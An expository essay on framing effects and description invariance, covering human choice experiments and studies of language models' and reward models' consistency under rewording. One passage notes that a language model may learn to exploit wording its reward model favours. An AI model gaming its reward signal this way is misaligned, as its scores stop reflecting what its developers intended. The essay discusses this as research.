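The weights, unlike the theory AX, can change choices even when the agent knows that the descriptions are equivalent. In an experiment by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, people thought Sunday was more likely to be the hottest day of the week when the question grouped the other days together than when it led them to consider each day separately. They knew about the other days in both cases. But people who know less about a subject seem more sensitive to such groupings. In another study, business students at Duke University estimated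 the chances that graduates' salaries would fall in different ranges. The way the researchers divided the ranges affected the estimates much more for Harvard law graduates than for graduates of the students' own programme.

The model has testable consequences. The ratio between the probabilities of two listed events must stay the same no matter how the description divides the remaining possibilities. In the coin example, "tails then heads" and "no heads" are equally likely under both descriptions. Ahn and Ergin also assume that someone comparing two contracts considers every event listed in either. A customer who sees the two surgery contracts side by side should then value them equally, even if they would pay more for the detailed one when seeing it alone.

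Researchers can sometimes measure the weights without looking at choices or probabilities. In a study that Ahn and Ergin describe, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people to rate the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and estimate the chance that one team would beat another at home. When they used the ratings as weights, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the aggregate estimates. The observer had no such independent evidence for the defaults in the disease problem.

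In this model, however, the description affects only beliefs, and values still depend on outcomes. The model therefore can't explain a framing effect when the text gives all the probabilities and the wording changes only what the outcome is called, as in the complete versions of the disease problem.

### Rewards for text

For people, an observer constructs an objective over descriptions after seeing their choices, but developers often train language models on such an objective directly. A *reward model* gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, where x and y are both texts. Developers adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from an earlier version.

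Let P(y | x) be the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the same probability for the earlier version, which is the reference distribution. Training then poses the same problem as choice with default probabilities, with the score in place of utility and the weight of the penalty, β, in place of the temperature. The solution is therefore

P(y | x) = q(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

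Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x)/q(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the best policy (the rule that gives P for each prompt). Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the differences between them.

This equation also works in reverse. Take any policy that gives every possible response a positive probability, and any reference distribution that does the same. Define the reward as

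r(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x)/q(y | x)].

Substituting this into the solution gives Z(x) = 1 and q(y | x) × P(y | x)/q(y | x) = P(y | x). The policy is therefore optimal for this reward, however inconsistent its responses are.

Direct preference optimisation, a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this identity. It uses people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, and assumes that the probability of preferring one depends on the difference between their rewards. The term β ln Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Developers can then write the difference in terms of P and q, and train the language model on the comparisons without first building a reward model.

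The identity applies to framing effects too. On average, Llama 4 Maverick took the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% of the time under loss wording. If β is 1 and the reference distribution gives both options equal probability, the reward for the safe option minus the reward for the gamble is ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66 under gain wording and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 under loss wording. These rewards don't conflict because the two prompts are different texts.

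A description objective therefore exists for every model of this kind, so finding one is not evidence that the model has stable values. The calculated reward also depends on the reference distribution. If the earlier version already chose the safe option 84% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other, the same calculation gives a reward difference of zero under both. Even developers who know the earlier version can recover only a reward for which the finished model would be optimal. If training stopped short of the optimum, that reward may differ from the one they used.

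### Do reward models give paraphrases the same score?

A separately trained reward model provides better evidence, because its scores exist before anyone uses them to explain a language model's choices. The usual training methods fit the reward model to people's scores or comparisons of particular texts, but don't directly require it to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how much wording matters to ten leading reward models of the time. They started from an existing test, RewardBench, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and the reward model should prefer the better one. They then altered the texts in 28 ways that were meant to preserve either their meaning or the ranking of the two responses. In the paraphrase condition, a language model reworded the prompt and both responses. This is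 how often four of the reward models preferred the better response:

| Reward model | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% | 68% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 82% |

Some of the decline may come from imperfect paraphrases, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. But these are net figures, so they may omit reversals that cancel out.

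Two other alterations more clearly preserve meaning. One replaced ordinary letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same to a reader, such as the Cyrillic "е". Accuracy for the smaller Skywork-Reward model fell from 90% to 59%, so its scores depended on differences that people can't see. The other changed the format of solutions to mathematics problems. In the original test, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the same model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, apparently because it had scored solutions partly on whether the answer was boxed.

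Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. To the usual error in predicting people's scores, they added the penalty

α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where y′ is a paraphrase of y and α sets the strength of the penalty. If this were zero for every pair of equivalent responses, the reward would depend only on what a response means, and it would satisfy description invariance for responses. In practice, the penalty helped with some kinds of text and not others:

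| Type of prompt | Loss of accuracy under paraphrase, standard training | Loss of accuracy under paraphrase, with penalty | Accuracy on original texts, standard training | Accuracy on original texts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 5.0 points | 1.4 points | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Difficult conversation | 6.6 points | 6.4 points | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Safety | 11.8 points | 3.9 points | 84.6% | 78.9% |
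| Reasoning | 4.9 points | 5.5 points | 86.6% | 84.9% |

The penalty also made the reward model more robust to alterations not used in training, but it lowered accuracy on the original texts in every category. Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model useful, since one that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent. To test whether the new reward model was more useful overall, Wu and colleagues had it and the standard one each pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. A language model acting as judge preferred the new reward model's picks more often, but it had also written the paraphrases used in training.

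These results don't show that reward models cause the framing effects in language models' choices. A language model trained to earn high scores may learn to exploit any wording its reward model favours. But the split Ge and colleagues found between conversational and reasoning Olmo models had already appeared once the models had learned to imitate example answers.

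## Does a fitted objective predict choices under new descriptions?

Every language model that gives each possible response a positive probability has some description objective that fits it, so fitting past choices is not enough. A useful objective must also rule out some behaviour and predict choices that the observer hasn't yet seen. These may be new pairings of options whose descriptions the observer has already used, or they may involve new descriptions. Framing effects mainly threaten predictions about choices with new descriptions.

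### A bonus for the option with the badge

Even a flexible model can rule out many patterns of choice. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) consider shoppers who always see the same products, while the seller changes which ones carry a badge such as "best-seller". A product x is worth u(x) without a badge and u(x) + v(x) with one. The bonus v(x) is never negative and doesn't depend on which other products have badges. The shopper chooses the product with the highest total.

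Cheung and Masatlioglu show that this model is equivalent to one axiom, *independence of irrelevant framed alternatives*: removing the badge from a product the shopper didn't choose must not change the choice. The model implies the axiom because removing the badge can only lower the total of a product that already lost. Conversely, if an observer has seen the shopper's choices for at least every set of up to three badges, and those choices satisfy the axiom, some u and v will reproduce them.

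With two products, there are four ways to place the badges and two possible choices for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 choice rules. Only six satisfy the axiom. Two always pick the same product. The other four pick the badged product when only one has a badge, and differ only when both or neither have one. The model therefore excludes a shopper who avoids badges. With three products, it allows 33 rules out of 3⁸ = 6,561.

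The model is less restrictive about the disease problem. If we treat gain wording as a badge, the gain version puts a badge on both programmes and the loss version on neither, so the model allows any combination of answers to the two versions. To test it, an experimenter would have to word the two programmes separately. If the model is right, someone who takes the sure option when both programmes have gain wording should still take it when only that option has gain wording.

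The model also restricts what a whole population can do. Suppose product a has 70% of the market when there are no badges, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. It seems natural that a loses customers as its rivals gain badges, but no population of these shoppers could produce such figures:

1. A badge on b alone draws 25% of all shoppers away from a, and so does a badge on c alone.
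2. Anyone who stays with a in both cases values it above b with its bonus and above c with its bonus, so they also stay when both have badges.
3. At most 25% + 25% = 50% of shoppers can therefore leave, and a must keep at least 20%.

Equivalently, the share of shoppers for whom each badge on its own would be enough to make them leave would have to be 70% − 45% − 45% + 10% = −10%. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that some population of these shoppers fits the data if no such share is negative for any product and any set of badges.

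### Counting the rankings

An observer could instead let the agent use several rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings it takes to explain an agent's choices from different menus. One of their examples is a diner who prefers chicken to steak, but orders steak if frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

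With N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices. To construct them, we pick an option b that the agent doesn't choose when everything is available. For each other option a, we write a ranking with a first and b second. If the agent chooses a from some menu, the ranking headed by a explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, some option x must be missing from the menu, and b comes first among the remaining options in the ranking headed by x. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero.

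They therefore suggest that an explanation means less the more rankings it needs, though they admit counting rankings is crude. For example, someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a very simple rule, but with 16 wines an observer would need four rankings to explain it.

An observer can account for framing effects by using a separate ranking for each wording. These rankings will fit any agent that is consistent within each wording, but they predict nothing about a wording the observer hasn't tried. Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings was easier to refute, because they used the same weights for every prompt and tested the mixture on new pairs of items.

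### Consistent in one format

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a language model, shows how much can depend on the format. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. They ran a test of 25 such decisions 100 times for each pair of goods.

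They scored each set of 25 decisions by how well a single utility function could explain it. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every decision. A score of 0.9 means that one fits if the chosen bundle only has to be at least as good as bundles costing no more than 90% of the budget. Chen and colleagues then changed the format in two ways. They restated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or they offered 11 ready-made bundles instead of a free division. These are the average scores:

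| | Risk | Now or later | Self or other | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices restated | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format, but changing the format reduced its scores more than theirs. In the original format, it almost always bought less of a good when the good's relative price rose. When the prices were restated, it hardly responded to them in the risk task, and in the task with payments to itself and someone else, it tended to buy slightly more of whichever payment had become more expensive. A utility function fitted to its choices in the original format would have predicted these choices badly, even though restating the prices didn't change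 which bundles it could afford.

An agent is *coherent within a frame* if some utility function explains its choices in that frame, and *invariant across frames* if the same function explains its choices in every frame. It can be coherent without being invariant, like the shopper whose ranking of beef and chicken depends on the label. GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly coherent in the original format and much less coherent in the others.

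### Utility engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the much broader claim that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They gave 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". For each pair, the model had to answer A or B to indicate which it preferred.

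They fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's value varies around its own mean μ with its own variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is one half. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its preferences between pairs left out of the fit. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%. Larger models were generally more predictable, and the largest had preference cycles in under 1% of the triples tested.

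This is good evidence of coherence within a frame. The pairs were new, but the usual test didn't reword the outcomes. The method also removes one framing effect, the order of the options, before fitting anything. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent between the two options and expresses this by answering "A" when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the utilities predict better after averaging over the two orders. But averaging would improve the fit whatever made the model favor "A", because it removes variation that no utility function over outcomes could explain. Savage's small bonus would be a better test. If a model that always picks the first option is indifferent, slightly improving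 the second option should make it switch.

They did test some new descriptions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated everything into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and put the question after long passages of computer code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. The result for translations is the most impressive, because translating rewords the outcomes themselves.

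Two rankings can correlate highly even when some close options are reversed. If a rewording swapped the first and second of 500 ranked outcomes, the third and fourth, and so on, it would reverse 250 comparisons, but the correlation would stay above 0.999. None of these changes contrasted gains with losses, a contrast that moved GPT-4o-mini's choices by 60 points in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios.

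### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested coherence and invariance separately in twelve models. Each option was an investment portfolio with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model answered with a single letter. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.00. When one portfolio had both a better return and less risk, all twelve models gave it a higher probability than the alternative.

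Two other tests went much worse. In the first, options A and B were the same portfolio. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 if the model gives both letters the same probability and 0 if it always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

The second test added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, which shouldn't affect the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. If the added portfolio multiplies or divides those odds by k, the score is 2/(1 + k). Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 in a single comparison would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

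The high transitivity scores don't conflict with these results, because Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before testing transitivity. High scores on the two invariance tests are ambiguous, since a model that chose at random would get a perfect score on both. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both partly because its preferences between portfolios were weak.

Buchanan and Foster consider the position bias economically harmless. They say that it appears only when the two portfolios are exactly the same, so the investor gets the same thing either way. Their own appendix contradicts this. They showed seven of the models many pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position each time:

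| Type of pair | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Different portfolios with equal fitted utility | 42% |

In the second and third rows, the order decides which of two different portfolios the investor gets. Their estimates also let us express the effect of position in points of expected annual return, by dividing its effect on the model's scores by the effect of one percentage point of return. On average, being listed first had about the same effect as an extra 2.2 points for Qwen 3 14B and 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For Gemma 4 31B, the effect was only 0.4 points and favoured the second position.

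Their argument still has some merit, since position never outweighed a clear advantage in 1,260 comparisons and mostly decided close choices. But a difference between options that has little effect on the model's choice may matter more to an investor.

### The same portfolios in other words

Buchanan and Foster also refitted the models' utilities after rewording the prompt. They assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is worth

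μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where β measures aversion to risk. One new version listed the figures in a compact format, and the other used different sentences. Here is β for four of the seven models they tested this way:

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
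| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Suppose Ministral has to choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and one with an 11% return and a 30% standard deviation. Ignoring position effects, the utility fitted to the original wording gives a 60% chance of choosing the safer portfolio, while the utility fitted to the compact list gives a 56% chance of choosing the riskier one. A fixed utility with a different amount of random error can't explain this change in the preferred option.

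A model that is stable under one kind of redescription can be unstable under another. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest possible score with identical portfolios, but its attitude to risk hardly changed with the wording. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score with identical portfolios, but the largest proportional change in β. An observer who has tested only one change of frame therefore can't assume that the objective will hold under others.

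When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models for an explanation before the choice, the position effect grew in three and reversed direction in the fourth. Ge and colleagues found that order hardly affected models trained to reason, but training a model to reason is different from asking an ordinary model to explain itself.

Training on the task worked much better. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a chosen β, and penalised any effect of position. On portfolio menus not used in training, the copies scored about 0.99 with identical portfolios. Their fitted values of β were 0.00009 and 0.0046, close to the targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Testing on new menus doesn't show that the trained preferences would hold under a new wording.

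### Letting the model answer "it depends"

The experiments with portfolios and states of the world all made the model pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model doesn't have to pick one. It compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. The *stated* ranking came from asking the model directly which of two values mattered more, and the *revealed* ranking from the actions it chose in 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other.

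When models had to choose both in direct questions about values and in dilemmas, the agreement between the two resulting rankings varied widely across models. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" to the direct questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. This usually made the stated ranking better at predicting the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

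When the dilemmas also allowed the same neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many gave neutral answers so often that few decisive choices remained, and a ranking built from so few choices is unreliable. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that those models act against their stated values.

When models could answer the direct questions neutrally, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice can hide this neutrality. Mazeika and colleagues treat the growing confidence of larger models as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete, but their prompt allowed only A or B. A utility function fitted to such answers ranks every pair, including pairs the model might have declined to rank, whereas a partial objective would leave those pairs unranked.

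Reminding models of their stated values didn't reliably make their choices more consistent with those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. Agreement improved for a few models but fell for many others, including the Claude models.

### Offering outcomes as rewards

If a fitted utility function describes what a model is trying to bring about, it should also predict what the model does when it isn't asked for a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities for outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

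They then gave the models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared each pair of pieces in both orders and judged which was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

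| Comparison | How often the first-named version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any overall effect is probably small. The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

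This result limits what the 94.4% accuracy shows. The utilities predict which outcome a model will pick when asked, but they failed to predict how well it would write to obtain one. This is not strictly a framing effect, because a model writing an essay isn't choosing between the two outcomes. An agent might value an outcome and still write equally well whatever the prize.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence from outside the A-or-B format. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The models still had to choose an outcome, so this task is much closer to the original test than writing an essay is.

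The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment wrote worse when promised a harmful outcome (last row of the table). This counts against the idea that they ignored the sponsor because they didn't believe the prize was real. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the judging. The drop in quality may therefore come from that training rather than from a general tendency to work harder for outcomes the model ranks higher.

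## Does an agent lose by choosing differently under different descriptions?

Framing effects make an agent harder for an observer to predict, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a reason to think they are bad for the agent too. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he set out laws connecting a person's preferences with their degrees of belief. He argued that anyone who broke these laws would choose differently depending on the exact form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. A cunning bettor could then make that person lose whatever happened.

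### Two prices for one bet

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), illustrates the argument with a bookmaker who buys and sells three contracts at fixed prices:

| The contract pays a pound of gold if | Price |
|---|---|
| Stewball wins | 1 ounce |
| Molly wins | 1 ounce |
| Stewball or Molly wins | 4 ounces |

A customer buys the first two contracts for two ounces in total and sells the bookmaker the third for four. If either horse wins, the customer collects a pound of gold and owes a pound. If neither wins, nobody owes anything, so the customer gains two ounces in every case. Philosophers use the term *Dutch book* for a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee the agent a loss.

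The first two contracts together pay exactly what the third pays, whichever horse wins. So the bookmaker has priced the same payoff at two ounces under one description and four under another. In Skyrms's reading, Ramsey uses the cunning bettor as a dramatic device. The loss is a symptom of a failure of extensionality, or description invariance.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends the same reading. He calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*: giving one thing two different values at the same time and letting both guide one's choices. Critics of Ramsey's argument point out that most people never meet a cunning bettor and could refuse to bet if they did. Armendt replies that this objection applies only to the story about the bettor, and that the person is still inconsistent. He also accepts that someone might do well to be inconsistent if the rewards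 were high enough.

This reading protects the argument but also weakens it. If the loss only illustrates the fault, pointing to the loss won't persuade anyone who doubts that valuing one thing in two ways is a fault. Armendt thinks it is hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue that it is one.

The bookmaker's case also assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, which may be false. Armendt imagines having $2 when the bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and he would accept the same bet on a five. But he wouldn't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. These choices are consistent, since the dollar amounts leave out the walk. Armendt responds by measuring payoffs in units of value instead of dollars. The difficulty doesn't arise when a single option has two labels, because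 there are no separate values to add.

### Selling the shopper her own beef

Suppose the shopper would pay $6 for a packet of beef labelled "75% lean" and would sell one labelled "25% fat" for $4. A butcher could buy her "25% fat" packet for $4, relabel it "75% lean" and sell it back to her for $6, leaving her with the same beef and $2 less.

The trick works only if the butcher controls the labels, the shopper doesn't recognise her old packet, and she cares about meat and money but not about labels. If she has a description objective under which the lean label itself is worth an extra $2, she has exchanged a $4 packet and $2 in cash for a $6 packet, so she has lost nothing by her own values. As Armendt says, it needn't be irrational to value different things differently, or to buy the expensive one while selling the cheap one.

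The butcher could secretly put the fat label back on overnight and repeat the trade. The shopper with a description objective would then be worse off, but only because he had damaged something she owned, as if he had dented her car before offering to repair it. Ramsey's argument therefore can't show that a description objective is irrational, but it suggests that we could find out whether she has one by telling her what the butcher did. If she feels cheated by the first trade, the label probably wasn't what she wanted to pay for.

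### A loss without a cunning bettor

People can also lose money when nobody is trying to trick them. Tversky and Kahneman's participants did so on paper when they made two decisions together:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Gain $240 (84% chose this) | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%) |
| Second decision | Lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%) |

The second gamble is the first with $1,000 subtracted from each result. The first gamble is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 to avoid the risk. The second gamble loses $750 on average, so taking the sure $750 loss would avoid an identical risk for free, but most people chose to gamble. Someone who made both of these choices could reverse them and be $10 richer with the same risk. Everyone who saw the totals written out chose the reversed combination.

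Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with stakes one-fiftieth as large and told 126 people that one in ten of them would play for real. The worse combination attracted 60%, compared with 73% in the original version. In a later replication, Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), converted the amounts to pounds and gave 190 people in a London laboratory one of four versions:

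| Largest amount at stake | Real money? | Presentation | Chose the worse combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | Yes | Two decisions | 28% of 53 |
| £10 | No | Two decisions | 34% of 44 |
| £1,000 | No | Two decisions | 54% of 48 |
| £10 | Yes | Totals for all four combinations | 0% of 45 |

The mistake was less common than in the original experiment, but it again disappeared when people saw the totals. In a survey of the general US population with large hypothetical stakes, showing the totals reduced its rate from 66% to 6%.

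Seeing the totals doesn't always help this much. In another pair of decisions from the survey, the worse combination gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, while a better one gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. About half the respondents chose the worse one when they saw two separate decisions, and 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

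They call the habit of judging each decision separately *narrow bracketing*, and prove that it can cause such losses even for people whom prospect theory doesn't describe. Suppose someone would give up as much as $30 on average to avoid a certain gamble, but only $10 if every result were $1,000 higher. This person would accept a sure amount $29 below the average of the first gamble instead of playing it, but would refuse a sure amount $11 below the average of the second. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and $18 more. Among people who maximise expected utility within each decision, the only ones safe from every such pair are those whose attitude to a risk never changes when all its results rise or fall by the same amount.

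Wording can produce the same loss. Suppose a health minister faces the disease problem in two regions, and the first region's report gives the number of people each programme would save, while the second's gives the number who would die. In the first region, the sure programme would save only 190 people, but the minister still chooses it. In the second, the sure programme would let 400 of 600 people die, and the minister chooses the gamble. If the minister reversed both choices, the gamble would be the same, but the sure programme would save 200 people instead of 190.

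A language model that answers each request in a new conversation can't see its other decisions, so it can't consider their combined effect. If a company let GPT-4o-mini manage many reserve funds, the model's reversals when the wording changed between gains and losses could cost the company money, whether or not the model valued money.

### Seeing both versions

Whether people correct themselves depends partly on whether they notice that two problems are the same. Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 people both the two-stage game, with its sure $30 or 80% chance of $45 in the second stage, and the plain version with the same overall chances. The answers, which they report in a note, were as follows:

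| | Plain version: chance of $30 | Plain version: chance of $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage game: $30 | 29 people | 83 people |
| Two-stage game: $45 | 21 people | 72 people |

Only 101 people, or 49%, chose consistently, and about 98 would have done so by chance if their answers to the two problems had been unrelated. The same people also answered a third problem, a straight choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. This third problem looks similar to the two-stage game but offers much better odds, and 76% of people gave matching answers to those two. People were therefore more consistent across problems that looked alike than across problems that were equivalent.

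People recognise some equivalent descriptions more easily than others. Only about a fifth of McKenzie and colleagues' participants changed their choice between the gain and loss wordings. But giving the same answer to both doesn't always mean that someone has corrected a mistake, because they may recognise the second version and repeat their first answer without thinking about which choice was better.

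Thinking harder seems to make people more consistent only when they can compare the versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, first showed each person one version of several problems. Asking people to justify their choices didn't reduce the framing effects, and people who enjoy thinking were just as susceptible as others. When each person answered both versions in a second study, the more thoughtful people were more consistent, according to Thomas and Millar's summary in their work on framing and ageing. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported a related result for intelligence in 2008. In university samples, framing effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*.

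Even a careful reader who sees only one wording has no inconsistency to correct, and noticing an inconsistency doesn't always resolve it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that comparing the two versions of the dominated pair shows which choice to give up, but comparing the two versions of the disease problem doesn't.

### Reasons in a different order

People can hold conflicting reasons for a long time without noticing the conflict. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, model how this could produce framing effects. In their model, an agent first considers propositions about the facts and what matters, then chooses by accepting or rejecting a *target proposition*, such as "the sure programme is better than the gamble". Her *initial disposition* on a proposition is the answer she would give if she considered it alone.

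She considers the propositions one at a time. If the ones she has already accepted imply that the next one is true or false, she judges it accordingly, even against her initial disposition. Otherwise she follows her disposition.

Suppose the shopper is disposed to accept these three propositions:

1. This beef is one quarter fat.
2. If beef is one quarter fat, she should leave it on the shelf.
3. She should not leave this beef on the shelf.

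Any two of them can be true together, but all three can't. What she does depends on where she starts:

| Order | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | The first two imply that she should leave the beef, so she rejects the third | Leaves it |
| 3, 1, 2 | The third and first together contradict the second, so she rejects the second | Buys it |

A "25% fat" label might prompt the first order, while a "75% lean" label might let her start from her good impression of the beef.

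Gold and List call an agent's dispositions *implicitly inconsistent* about a proposition if the agent is disposed to accept one consistent set of propositions that implies it and another consistent set that implies its negation. Here the first two propositions imply that she should leave the beef, and the third implies the opposite. Gold and List prove that considering propositions in different orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a target proposition if and only if the agent's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it.

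If two such groups exist, the agent can consider all of either group before the target. Because each group is consistent, accepting some of its members never forces her to reject the others, so she accepts the whole group and then whatever it implies about the target. Conversely, if one order leads her to accept the target and another leads her to accept its negation, then one group of propositions she was already disposed to accept must imply the target, and another must imply its negation.

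In the disease problem, "saved" might lead people to think that the sure programme certainly saves some people, that the gamble might save nobody, and that this risk isn't worth taking. "Die" might lead them to think that the sure programme condemns some people to death, that the gamble might spare everyone, and that condemning people is unacceptable. Many people would agree with all six statements, but the first three favour the sure programme and the last three favour the gamble.

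A framing effect in this model therefore requires both implicit inconsistency and wordings that prompt the right orders. The theorem does not establish when wordings do that, which is a question for psychologists. Gold and List cite some evidence from a related effect, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In a 1989 study, people who reversed their preferences in this way spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing.

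The theorem also assumes that the agent always keeps her earlier conclusions when they conflict with her disposition on a new proposition. Gold and List mention the opposite rule, under which she keeps the new disposition and revises what she accepted before. Under either rule, to avoid the problem entirely she would have to work out what all her reasons imply in every combination, which they note would take a lot of computation.

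### How hard is it to recognise an equivalent description?

Even recognising that two descriptions are equivalent can be hard. If the descriptions are built from 30 simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", there are over a billion combinations of true and false. A single combination that makes one description true and the other false shows that they differ, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving equivalence requires establishing that no such combination exists.

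Deciding whether two descriptions are equivalent is *co-NP-complete*. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Equivalence is this hard because a method that always recognised it could also solve satisfiability, the famously difficult problem of deciding whether a description could be true. A description could be true unless it is equivalent to a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", so the method would only need to check for that equivalence.

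An agent that was invariant under all such descriptions would have to solve this problem whenever it set a price. Suppose it pays nothing for a bet on a plain contradiction, but at least a little for a bet on anything that could be true. Invariance requires it to pay nothing for disguised contradictions as well, so its prices would reveal whether any description could be true. (An agent that valued every bet equally would be invariant without any effort, but its choices would be useless.)

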